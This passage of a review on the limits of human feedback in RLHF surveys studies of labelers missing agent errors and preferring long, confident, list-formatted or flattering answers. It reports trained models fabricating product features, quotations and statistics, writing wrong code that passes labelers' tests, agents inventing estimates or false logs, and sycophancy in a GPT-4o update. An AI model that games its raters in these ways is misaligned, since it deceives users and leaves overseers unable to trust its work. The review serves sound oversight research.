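The true values, $x = 1$ and $y = 0$, fit this equation, but so do $x = 0.75$ and $y = 1$, which would teach the agent that hiding a failure is better than succeeding. More labels of the same kind can't rule out the wrong values. Suppose there are also records with a minor warning, and the labeler believes that 30 percent of these are successes and the rest are hidden failures. The labeler's score of 0.3 for these records adds the equation $0.3x + 0.7y = 0.3$, and only the true values fit both equations.

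Lang and colleagues prove that, in general, if designers know the labelers' beliefs, the labels determine the total reward up to a constant and what the researchers call the ambiguity, meaning any change to the rewards that would leave all the labels the same. When there is no ambiguity, the labels identify the best policy, and small mistakes about the labelers' beliefs cause only small errors in the rewards. The researchers tried taking the labelers' beliefs into account in four simulated cases where the standard method failed to find the best policy. It worked in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck.

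In practice, nobody can write down what a labeler believes about every possible course of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest that people think in terms of features, such as whether the hand is holding the ball. If designers knew that labelers believed the hand was holding the ball, they could credit the approval to holding the ball instead of to blocking the camera. Lang and Forré prove that this recovers the objective if the labelers' beliefs vary enough between observations to separate the features. Designers don't need the labelers' exact list of features, only a model flexible enough to represent it. Lang and Forré propose building one from a large AI model but haven't tested the idea.

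### Rating before and after the outcome

Labelers can also lack information because the outcome hasn't happened yet. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulated shoppers who asked a chatbot about three products. Only the chatbot could see a table of the products' features. A purchase scored −1 if it failed to meet the shopper's requirement and up to 1, depending on its price, if it met the requirement. Buying nothing scored 0.

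When shoppers rated the chatbot right after the conversation, training raised their satisfaction while the true value of their purchases fell below zero. The chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When shoppers rated it after finding out whether the product met their needs, training raised both satisfaction and true value.

The same kind of rater gave much more useful labels after seeing the outcome, so missing information was what made the earlier labels less useful. But the labels that trained the chatbot came from a language model playing the shopper. In a separate online study with real participants, the chatbot trained with hindsight did better on both measures. This result is evidence that the training method works for users, but it doesn't show how much human labels would improve if people saw the outcome before rating.

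### People checking long agent records

An agent that works on a computer for many steps leaves a record that labelers can in principle read in full. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, tested whether people notice what it contains. Annotators judged 106 recordings of an agent using websites, with the task and a list of criteria in front of them. After seeing an automated checker's verdict and reasoning, they changed 16.6 percent of their judgments, nearly always from success to failure. In one case, the agent had filtered for weekly house cleaning on one site but recommended a cleaner from another source, with no sign that this cleaner came weekly. The annotator became more wary of "rewarding plausibility over verified completion".

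The annotators mostly erred by overestimating, as in deceptive inflation, although nothing was hidden from them. Some annotators may have deferred to the checker. Seeing its reasoning only slightly reduced the number of recordings whose outcome they disagreed about, from 22 to 18.

Three other studies used work with known errors, so they could count how many of them people caught. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked employees of a technology company to check answers that a web-browsing agent had found. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), 20 regular users of AI agents reviewed office tasks, such as screening job applicants. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people Python code that an agent had written. Some of it passed the available checks but violated a requirement.

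| Study | What people could see | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, second study | Full record and a flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% |
| | Full record and a summary linked to evidence | 52% |
| | Full record and a list of requirements and assumptions | 65% |
| Same team, third study | Full record | 54% |
| | Full record with linked requirements and assumptions | 54% |
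| *From Review to Reuse* | Chat, progress checklist and results | 30% |
| | The same, plus a diagram of the steps | 65% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Code, requirements and passing checks | 39% (caught and fixed) |

(The two figures of 54 percent, or 13 of 24 errors, follow from the averages that the third study reports.)

The rates depend heavily on which errors the researchers chose. In the programming study, people fixed one defect 8 percent of the time and another 75 percent. Comparisons within a study are therefore more informative than comparisons between studies.

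In 65 of 71 cases, the programmers checked the code beyond the required test, but only 40 of those checks addressed the particular requirements of the task. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again did not reveal the defect, but testing a charge with an equal refund would have, because the balance would not have come to zero. Across all tasks, 35 checks produced evidence of the defect, and in 5 of those cases the programmer misread it.

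People who missed a defect were nearly as confident as people who fixed one. In the first round, average confidence that the code met all requirements was 4.12 out of 5 for those who missed a defect and 4.30 for those who fixed one. This is close to the worked example, where a hidden failure and a success get the same score.

### Does showing more help?

Extra information helped most when it made the error easy to see. In one task from *From Review to Reuse*, the user's prompt had mixed up two groups of articles, so each went to the wrong place. With a diagram that showed the mix-up, 5 of 6 people caught it, compared with 1 of 6 without the diagram. In another task, the agent had accepted a job applicant from a fictional place as European. The diagram showed little about this error, and 3 of 6 people caught it, compared with 2 of 6 without the diagram. Every task in the study contained an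 error, so rejecting everything would have earned a perfect score. The diagram may therefore have helped partly by making people more suspicious rather than more accurate.

Reviewers also skipped much of what they could see. One accepted the applicant screening because the output had three rows for three résumés. Another didn't check a results sheet because it was long. Reviewers who looked only at the results were right in 1 of 10 sessions, while those who compared sources, such as the prompt and the results, were right in 17 of 23. Careful people may be more likely both to compare sources and to be right, so this doesn't prove that telling labelers to compare sources would work as well.

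In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, most participants found the agent's full record wordy, repetitive or hard to follow. When the agent couldn't find the youth price for an aquarium, it usually made up an estimate, and only half of the people affected noticed. Summarizing the steps made the record shorter but hid mistakes within them. People often approved a wrong answer because the agent's overall approach seemed reasonable. The record can also be false, and one participant believed a log that listed three items added to a shopping cart when the agent had added only two.

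The team's final design linked each requirement and assumption to the evidence for it. People caught no more errors with it than with the ordinary record, though when they caught one they did so faster, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. When they missed one, they were more confident, at 4.82 out of 7 instead of 3.64. A display that makes checking easier can thus make labelers more certain without making them more accurate. However, the study had only 12 participants, who could also search the web themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the two displays.

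Annotators who work through full records with detailed criteria often agree with one another. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), graduate students in AI agreed with a kappa of 0.77 to 0.88 when judging long computer tasks. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), graduate students who watched videos of phone tasks agreed on 88.4 percent of pairs, a kappa of about 0.77. Most people probably read less closely. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which seventeen developers described spot-checking their agents' work.

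The expert annotators of AgentRewardBench, a public collection of web-agent recordings, agreed with one another 89.3 percent of the time. Yet when Rosset and colleagues had an expert recheck 30 recordings that those annotators had labeled successful, the expert judged 8 to be failures. The expert applied the team's own guidelines, so some of the difference may reflect different standards. But in at least one case, the annotators had accepted a picture of a phone screen when the task was to find a picture of a desktop screen.

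## Which features of an answer lead labelers to prefer a wrong one?

Many of the reviewers in the previous section approved work even though they had evidence of an error in front of them. A labeler with only a few minutes to judge a long answer has to rely on features that are quick to see, such as its length, its tone or whether it quotes a source. Researchers can tell when this leads to a wrong choice by using questions with verified answers.

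Judging answers by features such as supporting quotations is usually sensible. Suppose 80 percent of right answers include a supporting quotation and only 30 percent of wrong ones do. A labeler compares one right and one wrong answer, picks the one with a quotation, and flips a coin if both or neither has one. This labeler will be right 75 percent of the time without checking the facts.

Labelers prefer a wrong answer to a right one 10 percent of the time when the wrong answer has no quotation, and 60 percent when it has one. Correcting an answer without adding a quotation gains nothing. Training on these labels therefore favors answers with quotations, real or made up. Once every answer has one, the labeler's rule does no better than chance.

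### Answers trained to convince

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens with real people. In its question-answering task, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The ground truth came from three to five people who had read the passage without a time limit. The 35 labelers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students hired through the freelancing site Upwork, could see the passage but had only three minutes. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which most people need about 15 minutes to read.

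In the programming task, 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering had 10 minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem. They could write and run their own tests. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests, an average of 34 per problem.

Labelers had a financial incentive to judge correctly. The question-answering group earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one. Programmers earned between $1 and $9, depending on whether they were right and how sure they said they were. A programmer who was guessing would earn $5 on average by claiming certainty and only $2 by admitting doubt, so the programmers' stated confidence is a poor measure of how sure they were.

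The team trained two small open models, Llama-2-7B for the questions and Deepseek-Coder-7B for the programs. For the questions, they tried a task-specific reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and a general one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots. They had too few human judgments to train a reward model for programming, so they imitated how labelers test programs. People in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so a program earned the reward by passing the benchmark's two simplest tests.

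Labelers then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which.

| Task and reward | Labelers' error rate before | After | Wrong outputs approved before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

(The last two columns cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.)

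Training barely changed how often the outputs were correct, but approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. With the task-specific reward, labelers ended up less accurate than chance. Programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so reduced effort doesn't explain the errors. Error rates rose for 71 to 90 percent of labelers, depending on the task and reward, which means the effect wasn't limited to a few gullible people.

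Before training, an argument for a wrong answer sometimes supported one choice at the start and the other at the end. After training, the arguments were more consistent, and their fabricated quotations and statistics were more convincing. Wrong programs now often passed every test labelers wrote. One passed all four of its labeler's tests and left the labeler certain it was correct, although it failed nearly three quarters of the benchmark's tests. The programs were also harder to read, which led labelers to rely on testing.

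As a control, the team trained models on the true reward, which was given only for correct answers and for programs that passed every test. People judged the results on 160 of the original 250 problems. Correctness rose, and the models misled labelers far less often when they were wrong. So reinforcement learning doesn't make wrong answers convincing by itself, and flaws in the other rewards probably caused the problem. Labelers also made the opposite mistake of failing to credit correct outputs. Their approval rose only slightly or even fell, although more outputs were correct. On the questions, training hadn't improved the arguments, and labelers often answered that they were unsure. Designers who relied on the change in approval would have preferred the persuasive models to the more accurate ones.

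### Was the training realistic?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute Wen and colleagues' presentation of their training as standard practice. They found in the code that, during training on the questions, the model received only about the first 482 tokens of each passage. GPT-4o, which they used to check these excerpts, judged that 86 to 88 percent didn't contain enough to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument, without any of the passage. A model trained this way can learn to sound right but can hardly learn to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, their model chose the same answer letter about 98 percent of the time.

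The critics then gave both the model and the general reward model the full passages, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. The general reward model had learned from ordinary people's preferences, so those preferences evidently carry information about correctness that a reward model can use if it has the passage. Wen's team replied that they had limited the information by design, because human evaluation is limited in the same way.

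The programming task had a milder version of this issue. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a limit on output length may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs.

The critics didn't repeat the study with human labelers, and their objections don't undermine its main lesson about them. People had the passage and still approved wrong answers more often when the arguments for them were better. How often ordinary training produces well-argued wrong answers is still an open question.

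### Length

Wen's trained answers differed from the earlier ones in many ways at once, but other experiments change one feature at a time. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, varied the length of explanations on questions with verified answers. They asked 179 people how likely a language model's answer was to be right. The answers had no explanation (about 9 words in total), a short explanation (typically 24 to 34 words) or a long one (64 to 115 words).

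People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, evidently whether the answers were right or wrong. The longer explanations did not make them better at telling the two apart. The chance that a random right answer got a higher rating than a random wrong one was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The difference between 0.54 and 0.57 is small enough to be chance.

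Most participants lacked the subject knowledge to check the answers themselves. They rated one answer at a time, so the experiment doesn't show directly how they would choose between two. But the same habit would lead them to prefer a wrong answer with a long explanation over a right one with a short explanation.

*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found the same pattern in actual comparisons of answers to clinical cases. The preferred answers were systematically longer and tended to be weaker on the qualities that matter most for safety. This is a correlation, so something other than length may explain part of the preference.

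### Confident tone

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave language models hidden instructions to sound either cautious or authoritative. The models summarized news articles, described products and answered how-to questions. Crowdworkers marked factual errors and were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then checked a sample more carefully.

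| Tone | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers thought the confident answers were the most accurate and the cautious ones the least, but the researchers found the opposite. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

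The researchers' sample was small. Their percentages appear to represent 6 of 48 cautious answers and 14 of 57 confident ones, so the true difference in accuracy is uncertain. They also weren't neutral judges, since they were testing their own hypothesis. Still, crowdworkers reported more than half as many errors as the researchers did in cautious answers, but only about a tenth as many in confident ones.

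Confident answers also received higher ratings for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. That could mean people reward confidence, or that good answers sound confident. Steyvers and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by wording the same answers differently. People judged an answer much more likely to be right if it began with "I am sure" than if it began with "I am not sure", whether or not it was correct.

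### Lists and other formatting

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite answers as lists and then rewrite the lists as ordinary prose. To isolate the effect of formatting, they compared each list with its prose rewrite instead of the original answer, which cancels out most of the other changes that rewriting introduces. Three people judged each of the 100 pairs.

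The reward models tested chose the answer with a list 89.5 percent of the time, and people chose it about as often. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from real training data, people also favored lists, picking the answer with a list 65.5 percent of the time when the other answer had none.

The experiment suggests that formatting can decide which answer people prefer when two seem about equally good, as many pairs will to a labeler who can't check the facts. It doesn't show that people would choose an incorrect list over a correct paragraph, because the two rewrites had much the same content.

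The team ran the same test for length, jargon, vagueness and flattery. Averaged over all five features, the correlation with people's choices was −0.12, so people slightly preferred answers without them, while for a strong reward model it was +0.36. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the majority of people on more than half of the pairs.

Slight preferences in the training data may explain part of this gap. When only one answer contained jargon, people chose it 54.4 percent of the time. Those answers may have been better in other ways, but a reward model that can't detect those qualities may learn to reward the jargon instead. People's labels can therefore teach a system to produce a feature they dislike.

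### Agreement with the user

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people prefer sycophantic replies, which tell users what they want to hear, to truthful ones. For each of 266 common misconceptions, five crowdworkers without internet access compared two replies to a user who believed it. One reply explained the mistake and the other agreed with the user. To make the agreeing reply persuasive, the team used whichever of 4,096 versions a reward model scored highest. The crowdworkers mostly preferred the truthful reply, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize as false.

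The reward model used to train Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot, did worse. On the hardest misconceptions, it preferred a well-argued reply that agreed with the misconception to an explained correction 45 percent of the time. Across all misconceptions, it preferred the agreeing reply to a correction without an explanation 95 percent of the time.

The crowdworkers didn't hold the mistaken beliefs themselves, so the experiment shows that a persuasive argument can fool people, but not that people reward agreement with their own views. To look for evidence of that, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data in terms of 23 features. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. But no single feature changed the probability of an answer being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and people were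 also more likely to choose truthful answers.

Labelers' preference for answers that agree with the user may be partly reasonable, because users are often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore separated the cases by whether the user's claim was correct. They used a language model to grade each claim's correctness and how far each answer agreed with it. Its grades matched human judgments about 92 percent of the time. The table shows, in percentage points, how often labelers preferred the answer that agreed more with the claim, minus how often they preferred the one that agreed less.

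| User's claim | Anthropic's data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Correct, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Disputed, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Wrong, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two answers most often agreed with the user equally. In Anthropic's data, the preference for agreement is much weaker when the user is wrong about morals or relationships than when the user is right about facts. In Community Alignment, which collected choices from people in five countries, the preference reverses. These results weaken the claim that people generally reward flattery.

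Chatbot Arena is the exception. Its voters are real users who may be asking about their own lives, while Anthropic's crowdworkers were paid to hold conversations. People may mind a correction more when the mistake is their own. But the two answers there usually come from different models, so the more agreeable one may also have won for other reasons.

Paid labelers also showed little preference for flattery in a controlled test from 2025. When Bharadwaj and colleagues added excessive agreement to an answer and kept the rest similar, people chose the flattering version only about half the time. Language models acting as judges chose it roughly 75 to 85 percent of the time.

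### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

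The designers' objective was clear in this case, since OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy. But the company had no test for sycophancy before release. Its automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the update. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' response, and later called this "the wrong call".

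The trial couldn't have caught the problem reliably, because it relied on the same kind of judgment as the new reward, a risk OpenAI researchers had warned of in 2019. The testers who had doubts knew the Model Spec well and were judging for the company, while users were only reporting whether they liked a reply. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, which suggests users might have rated the same replies differently later.

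The case is weaker evidence than an experiment because the update combined several changes, including some to the model's memory of past conversations. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and hasn't published how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

### Older and newer models

The clearest evidence that these features lead people to accept wrong answers comes from studies of older models. Hosking's team used 2023 models such as Llama 2 and Falcon, Sharma's used early versions of Claude, Wen's used two small models from 2023, and Steyvers's used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o.

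Most of the newer studies address a different question. The 2025 rewriting experiment used answers from GPT-4o, but it measured what people prefer when the content stays much the same, and it included no answers verified to be wrong. The 2026 sycophancy study used a recent model as its grader, but Anthropic's dataset dates from 2022, so its answers come from much weaker models.

Today's models make fewer mistakes, so a labeler who trusts a confident, detailed answer will be right more often than in 2023. The mistakes that remain are probably harder to spot, and Sharma's crowdworkers did worst on the hardest misconceptions. It is unclear which effect is larger.

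### When the feature is a virtue

A labeler who prefers a longer answer may want more information, and a list can be easier to follow than a paragraph. If the designers want answers that are useful to read, these preferences are part of the ordering they intend. Researchers therefore have to separate how much a feature helps the reader from how much it hides mistakes.

*One Bias After Another* (2026), a study of reward models, tests whether padding changes the scores of equally correct solutions, and whether it can raise a wrong solution's score above a right one's. It uses grade-school mathematics because a solution can be short or long and still be right. The study doesn't require reward models to ignore length in every task.

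The effect of length is harder to isolate when quality has no single measure. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the better answer was also the longer one in 99.3 percent of the original pairs, so a labeler who always chose the longer answer would have scored almost perfectly. The human labelers chose the better answer 66.9 percent of the time, so they clearly weren't just choosing by length. The researchers later replaced the weaker answer in each pair with a new one that was longer than the better answer, and asked 12 of the labelers to judge again. They warn that even this doesn't isolate length, because a longer answer may contain more useful analysis.

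Penalizing a feature everywhere can also increase a reward model's disagreement with people. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on extra pairs in which the worse answer had the unwanted feature. This reduced disagreement by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness but raised it from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for lists, because people did prefer lists.

A confident tone is useful to labelers if it depends on how likely the answer is to be right. Steyvers and colleagues used their data to simulate a model that outputs "I am sure" only when its internal probability for the answer is high, and "I am not sure" when it is low. People still trusted a confident tone, but their confidence now matched the model's accuracy more closely, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

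## How much do better instructions help?

Labelers who favor long or confident answers might stop if asked to. Better instructions are cheap because they require no new staff or extra labels. The 2020 summarization project changed too many things at once to show how much the instructions helped, so the best evidence comes from experiments that change little besides the instructions.

Instructions can give labelers the objective itself, for example that a robot that falls is worse than one that stays upright. They can also show labelers who already know the objective how to use it to make a choice. Success at one is weak evidence of success at the other.

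### Examples and checks in a driving task

In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) tried to get useful labels from people with no research experience in reinforcement learning or robotics. They paid about 100 workers, aged 18 to 45 and from many professions, to compare clips of simulated robots, video games and self-driving cars.

The researchers tested their instructions on a left turn at an intersection. They labeled 300 clips, and five workers labeled 100 clips in each of three settings. In the first, workers saw only the task description. In the second, they also saw five examples the researchers had labeled, with a detailed explanation of each. In the third, the researchers also checked the workers' labels against their own and discarded labels that fell below a cutoff. Accuracy rose with each setting, and agreement with the researchers reached 98 percent in the third.

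As with the dismissals in the 2020 project, the filter may explain part of the gain. Suppose that three workers each agree with the researchers 98 percent of the time, one 80 percent and one 70 percent. Dropping the last two raises the average from about 89 percent to 98. The team also used the checks to find common problems and improve the task description, so some of the gain at this step may have come from clearer wording. The benefit of the five examples is better evidence that instructions help, though practice may also have helped if the same people went through the settings in order.

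The description left little to interpret, so labelers didn't have to decide for themselves what good driving is. A car that reached the finish line beat one that didn't, and a car that crashed or left the road lost to one that did neither. If these rules didn't settle the comparison, the car with the higher average speed won, unless the speeds differed by less than 0.2 meters per second. Agreement of 98 percent would be much more surprising for a task like summarization, where researchers in the 2020 project agreed with each other on only 73 percent of pairs.

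The team then trained agents on filtered labels from the crowd. The table shows how often the cars completed three driving tasks successfully.

| Task | Scripted labels | Crowd labels | Designed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising on a straight road | 55% | 62% | 71% |
| Left turn | 52% | 70% | 53% |
| Avoiding a car that cuts in | 81% | 80% | 85% |
| Average | 63% | 71% | 70% |

On the left turn, crowd labels led to far more successes than the reward the researchers designed. That reward combined eight factors, including several penalties, while the instructions put arriving and not crashing above everything else. In one example, the car trained on the designed reward hit the vehicle in front, while the car trained on crowd labels stopped and waited. The instructions probably helped because they prioritized what the success rate measures. But each figure comes from only three training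 runs, and we cannot separate the effect of the instructions from that of the filter without agents trained on unfiltered labels.

In Breakout, agents trained on crowd labels scored 33.5 on average, compared with 3.0 for agents trained on scripted labels and 79.9 for an agent trained on the true reward. In the 2018 result, human labels did clearly worse than scripted ones because labelers cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. Under the new instructions, labelers were told that the goal was to destroy the wall and that the clip with more points was better, and they were asked to play the game for at least ten minutes. These instructions may not explain the reversal, because a scripted labeler can't misread the objective and its agents still scored only 3.0. Something other than understanding the objective must have a large effect on these scores.

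On the simulated robots, crowd labels gave slightly worse results than scripted labels with the standard reward model and the most reliable of three training algorithms. Average scores were 73 for crowd labels and 74 for scripted labels on the running and hopping tasks, 56 and 59 in mazes, and 49 and 53 for a robot hand. With another algorithm, the running and hopping scores were 52 and 75. Filtered labels from well-instructed people can therefore be about as useful as scripted ones, but the choice of algorithm can matter much more than the difference between them.

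### Teaching people how to choose

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught all their participants the rewards of the delivery game before collecting any labels. Their experiments therefore show whether people who know the objective can be brought to choose by partial return (the sum of the rewards in a clip) or by regret (how far the choices in a clip fall short of the best). They don't show whether instructions can convey an objective.

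The researchers tried three interventions: showing each clip's partial return or regret beside it, teaching people one of the rules, and changing only the question. The table shows how often people's choices matched the intended rule.

| Change | People (changed group / control) | Intended rule | Match in control group | Match after change | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number displayed | 39 / 42 | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | Yes |
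| | 43 / 42 | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | Yes |
| Lesson | 10 / 10 | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | Yes |
| | 10 / 10 | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | Yes |
| Lesson, then a new game | 10 / 10 | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | Yes |
| | 10 / 10 | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | No |
| New question | 9 / 9 | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | Yes |
| | 9 / 9 | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | No |

The groups that saw a number weren't told to use it, but their choices moved a long way toward it. This shows that people are easy to influence. However, designers can't use this method, because calculating the number requires the reward they want to learn.

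A lesson avoids this problem. Participants learned to calculate the quantity for their rule and then practiced on 18 pairs of clips, with feedback on the last 12. The researchers also told them how not to choose. For example, they told the partial-return group not to pick a van just because it looked likely to score more later.

The partial-return group followed a rule that they only partly accepted. They averaged 4.2 on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always) when asked how often they agreed that the better path was the one with the higher score so far. The regret group averaged 6.3 for its own rule. Labelers can evidently put aside some of their own judgment when designers ask them to, which is useful if the designers have chosen the right rule.

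Designers will usually need the lesson to carry over to a new task. They can teach with a game whose rewards they know, but they need labels for tasks whose rewards they can't write down. To test this, the researchers taught the rules in the delivery game and collected labels in a game with different rewards, about a spaceship flying to Earth. The lesson in partial return carried over, but the lesson in regret made no difference.

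The team suspects that learning regret and then a second game tired people out. The regret group did find it harder to focus than the partial-return group, but its average answer was only 2.4 on a scale where 7 meant "very difficult". It also rated its skill at working out the quantity it was taught lower, at 4.6 out of 7 against 6.0. A simpler explanation is that the lesson had less room to help, because the control group already matched regret on 73 percent of pairs. But the lesson had raised the match from 69 to 75 percent in the original game, so this may not fully explain the result.

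### Changing only the question

The researchers asked the control group, "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead raised the match with partial return by 10 points. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect on the match with regret. The neutral question already seems to make most people think about good decisions.

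The researchers repeated the test in a version of the game that involves luck. A van that drives into a tunnel comes out of a tunnel picked at random, so a good decision can turn out badly. This makes it possible to test Knox and colleagues' suspicion that the wording of the question determines whether people judge decisions or outcomes. With ten people per group, the question about decision-making again had no significant effect, and the match with regret fell from 65.9 to 61.2 percent. Another question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to draw attention to where the van ended up, but by one measure it made people's choices fit regret significantly better.

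Designers therefore can't rely on their own sense of which questions will work. The team had chosen the questions about outcomes and decision-making by an internal vote, but only the one about outcomes clearly worked.

The significance tests overstate the certainty of all these results because they treat each choice as separate evidence. A person who misunderstands the rule will make the same mistake on many of their 50 pairs, and in a group of nine or ten, one such person can move the match rate by several points. The participants were also unusually attentive, because the team dropped 19 of 49 people from the main lesson experiment and 33 of 60 from the first question experiment, mostly or entirely for failing checks of whether they understood the game and paid attention.

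### When following the rule makes the reward worse

In the lesson experiment, people who had learned partial return gave labels that fit the algorithm's assumption much better than the control group's did. But when the researchers used those labels to learn rewards under that assumption, the resulting agents achieved near-perfect driving less often than agents based on the control group's labels.

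The likely cause is that partial-return labels on equally long clips don't reveal the reward for each move, and the experiment included few pairs in which one trip ended early. When the team added 50 such pairs with scripted labels, results improved for all groups.

People's natural tendency to judge by regret may even have helped the control group, since an algorithm that wrongly treats regret as reward can still learn good behavior. Teaching people to judge by partial return instead removes that advantage. So before designers train labelers to fit an algorithm's assumption, they need to check that perfect labels of that kind would identify the right behavior.

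Teaching labelers about regret had better results. Rewards learned from their labels led to near-perfect driving more often than rewards learned from the control group's labels. This was true even in the spaceship game, where the lesson hadn't made labels match regret more closely. With ten people per group, the spaceship result may be luck.

### Asking for facts or for a verdict

Designers who don't trust labelers' overall judgment often split the objective into features that are easier to check. A content policy, for example, might forbid obscene language and threats. Labelers then report whether each feature is present, and a formula turns their answers into a verdict. This makes the instructions more precise, but the verdicts can differ from those people give when asked directly.

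Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that asking people which features an object has does not produce the same labels as asking them whether it breaks a rule. They wrote four simple rules, for office or school clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments in an online forum. Each rule banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. One group saw the objects without the rule and reported which features were present. The researchers counted an object as a violation if a person reported any of the three. Another group saw the rule, said whether the object broke it, and then picked the features that justified their answer. For each rule, each group gave 20 answers on each of 2,000 objects.

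People who reported only features produced more violations than people who judged whether the rule was broken, so judging a rule involves more than checking the facts. The average gap was between 15 and 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points for clothing and comments. People who knew the rule also reported 11 of the 12 features less often.

The researchers also report the average size of the gap regardless of direction, which was about 10 points for clothing and comments. This average is weaker evidence than it seems, because two groups of 20 people would differ by about 13 points on average by chance alone if opinion on an object were evenly divided. The consistent direction of the gap is much stronger evidence. So is the result for meals, where the two groups differed significantly on 37.8 percent of individual meals, and on 63 percent of the meals on which people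 disagreed most.

Telling people about the setting did not close the gap between them and the people who knew the rule. The same outfit may seem revealing at work but not at a party, so the researchers tested whether people who knew the rule simply understood the situation better. They told a third group about the setting, for example that the clothes were for an office or school, but still asked only about features. For meals and dogs, the extra context made no significant difference. It also didn't matter whether people gave their verdict before or after they picked the features.

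Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give others the benefit of the doubt when they know they are passing judgment. A mistaken verdict can harm somebody, while a mistake about sugar content is only a wrong description. This explanation fits the data, though the experiment didn't measure people's reasons.

The difference carried over to models trained on the labels. Those trained on feature reports predicted people's verdicts less accurately and flagged too many objects. The loss in accuracy was comparable to adding noise to 20 to 40 percent of the training labels, or discarding 50 to 95 percent of the training data. The test used other people's verdicts as the ground truth, so it doesn't prove that the feature reports were wrong. A school that wants its meal policy applied literally might prefer the stricter labels, but a designer who wants to reproduce how people apply the policy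 should ask for verdicts.

### Would comparisons avoid the problem?

The experiment used yes-or-no questions, while most RLHF data are comparisons. If people who pass judgment simply require more evidence for every object, the order of the objects stays the same, so comparisons would not change. But the formula that combines the features can still change the order.

Suppose that one meal has three doubtful features, each of which 40 percent of people report. If they report them independently, the share who report at least one is

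$$1 - (1 - 0.4)^3 = 0.78$$

Another meal has only one feature, a fairly clear one that 75 percent of people report. The formula ranks the meal with three doubtful features as worse, by 78 percent to 75. People who give doubtful cases the benefit of the doubt would probably rank the meal with the one fairly clear feature as worse.

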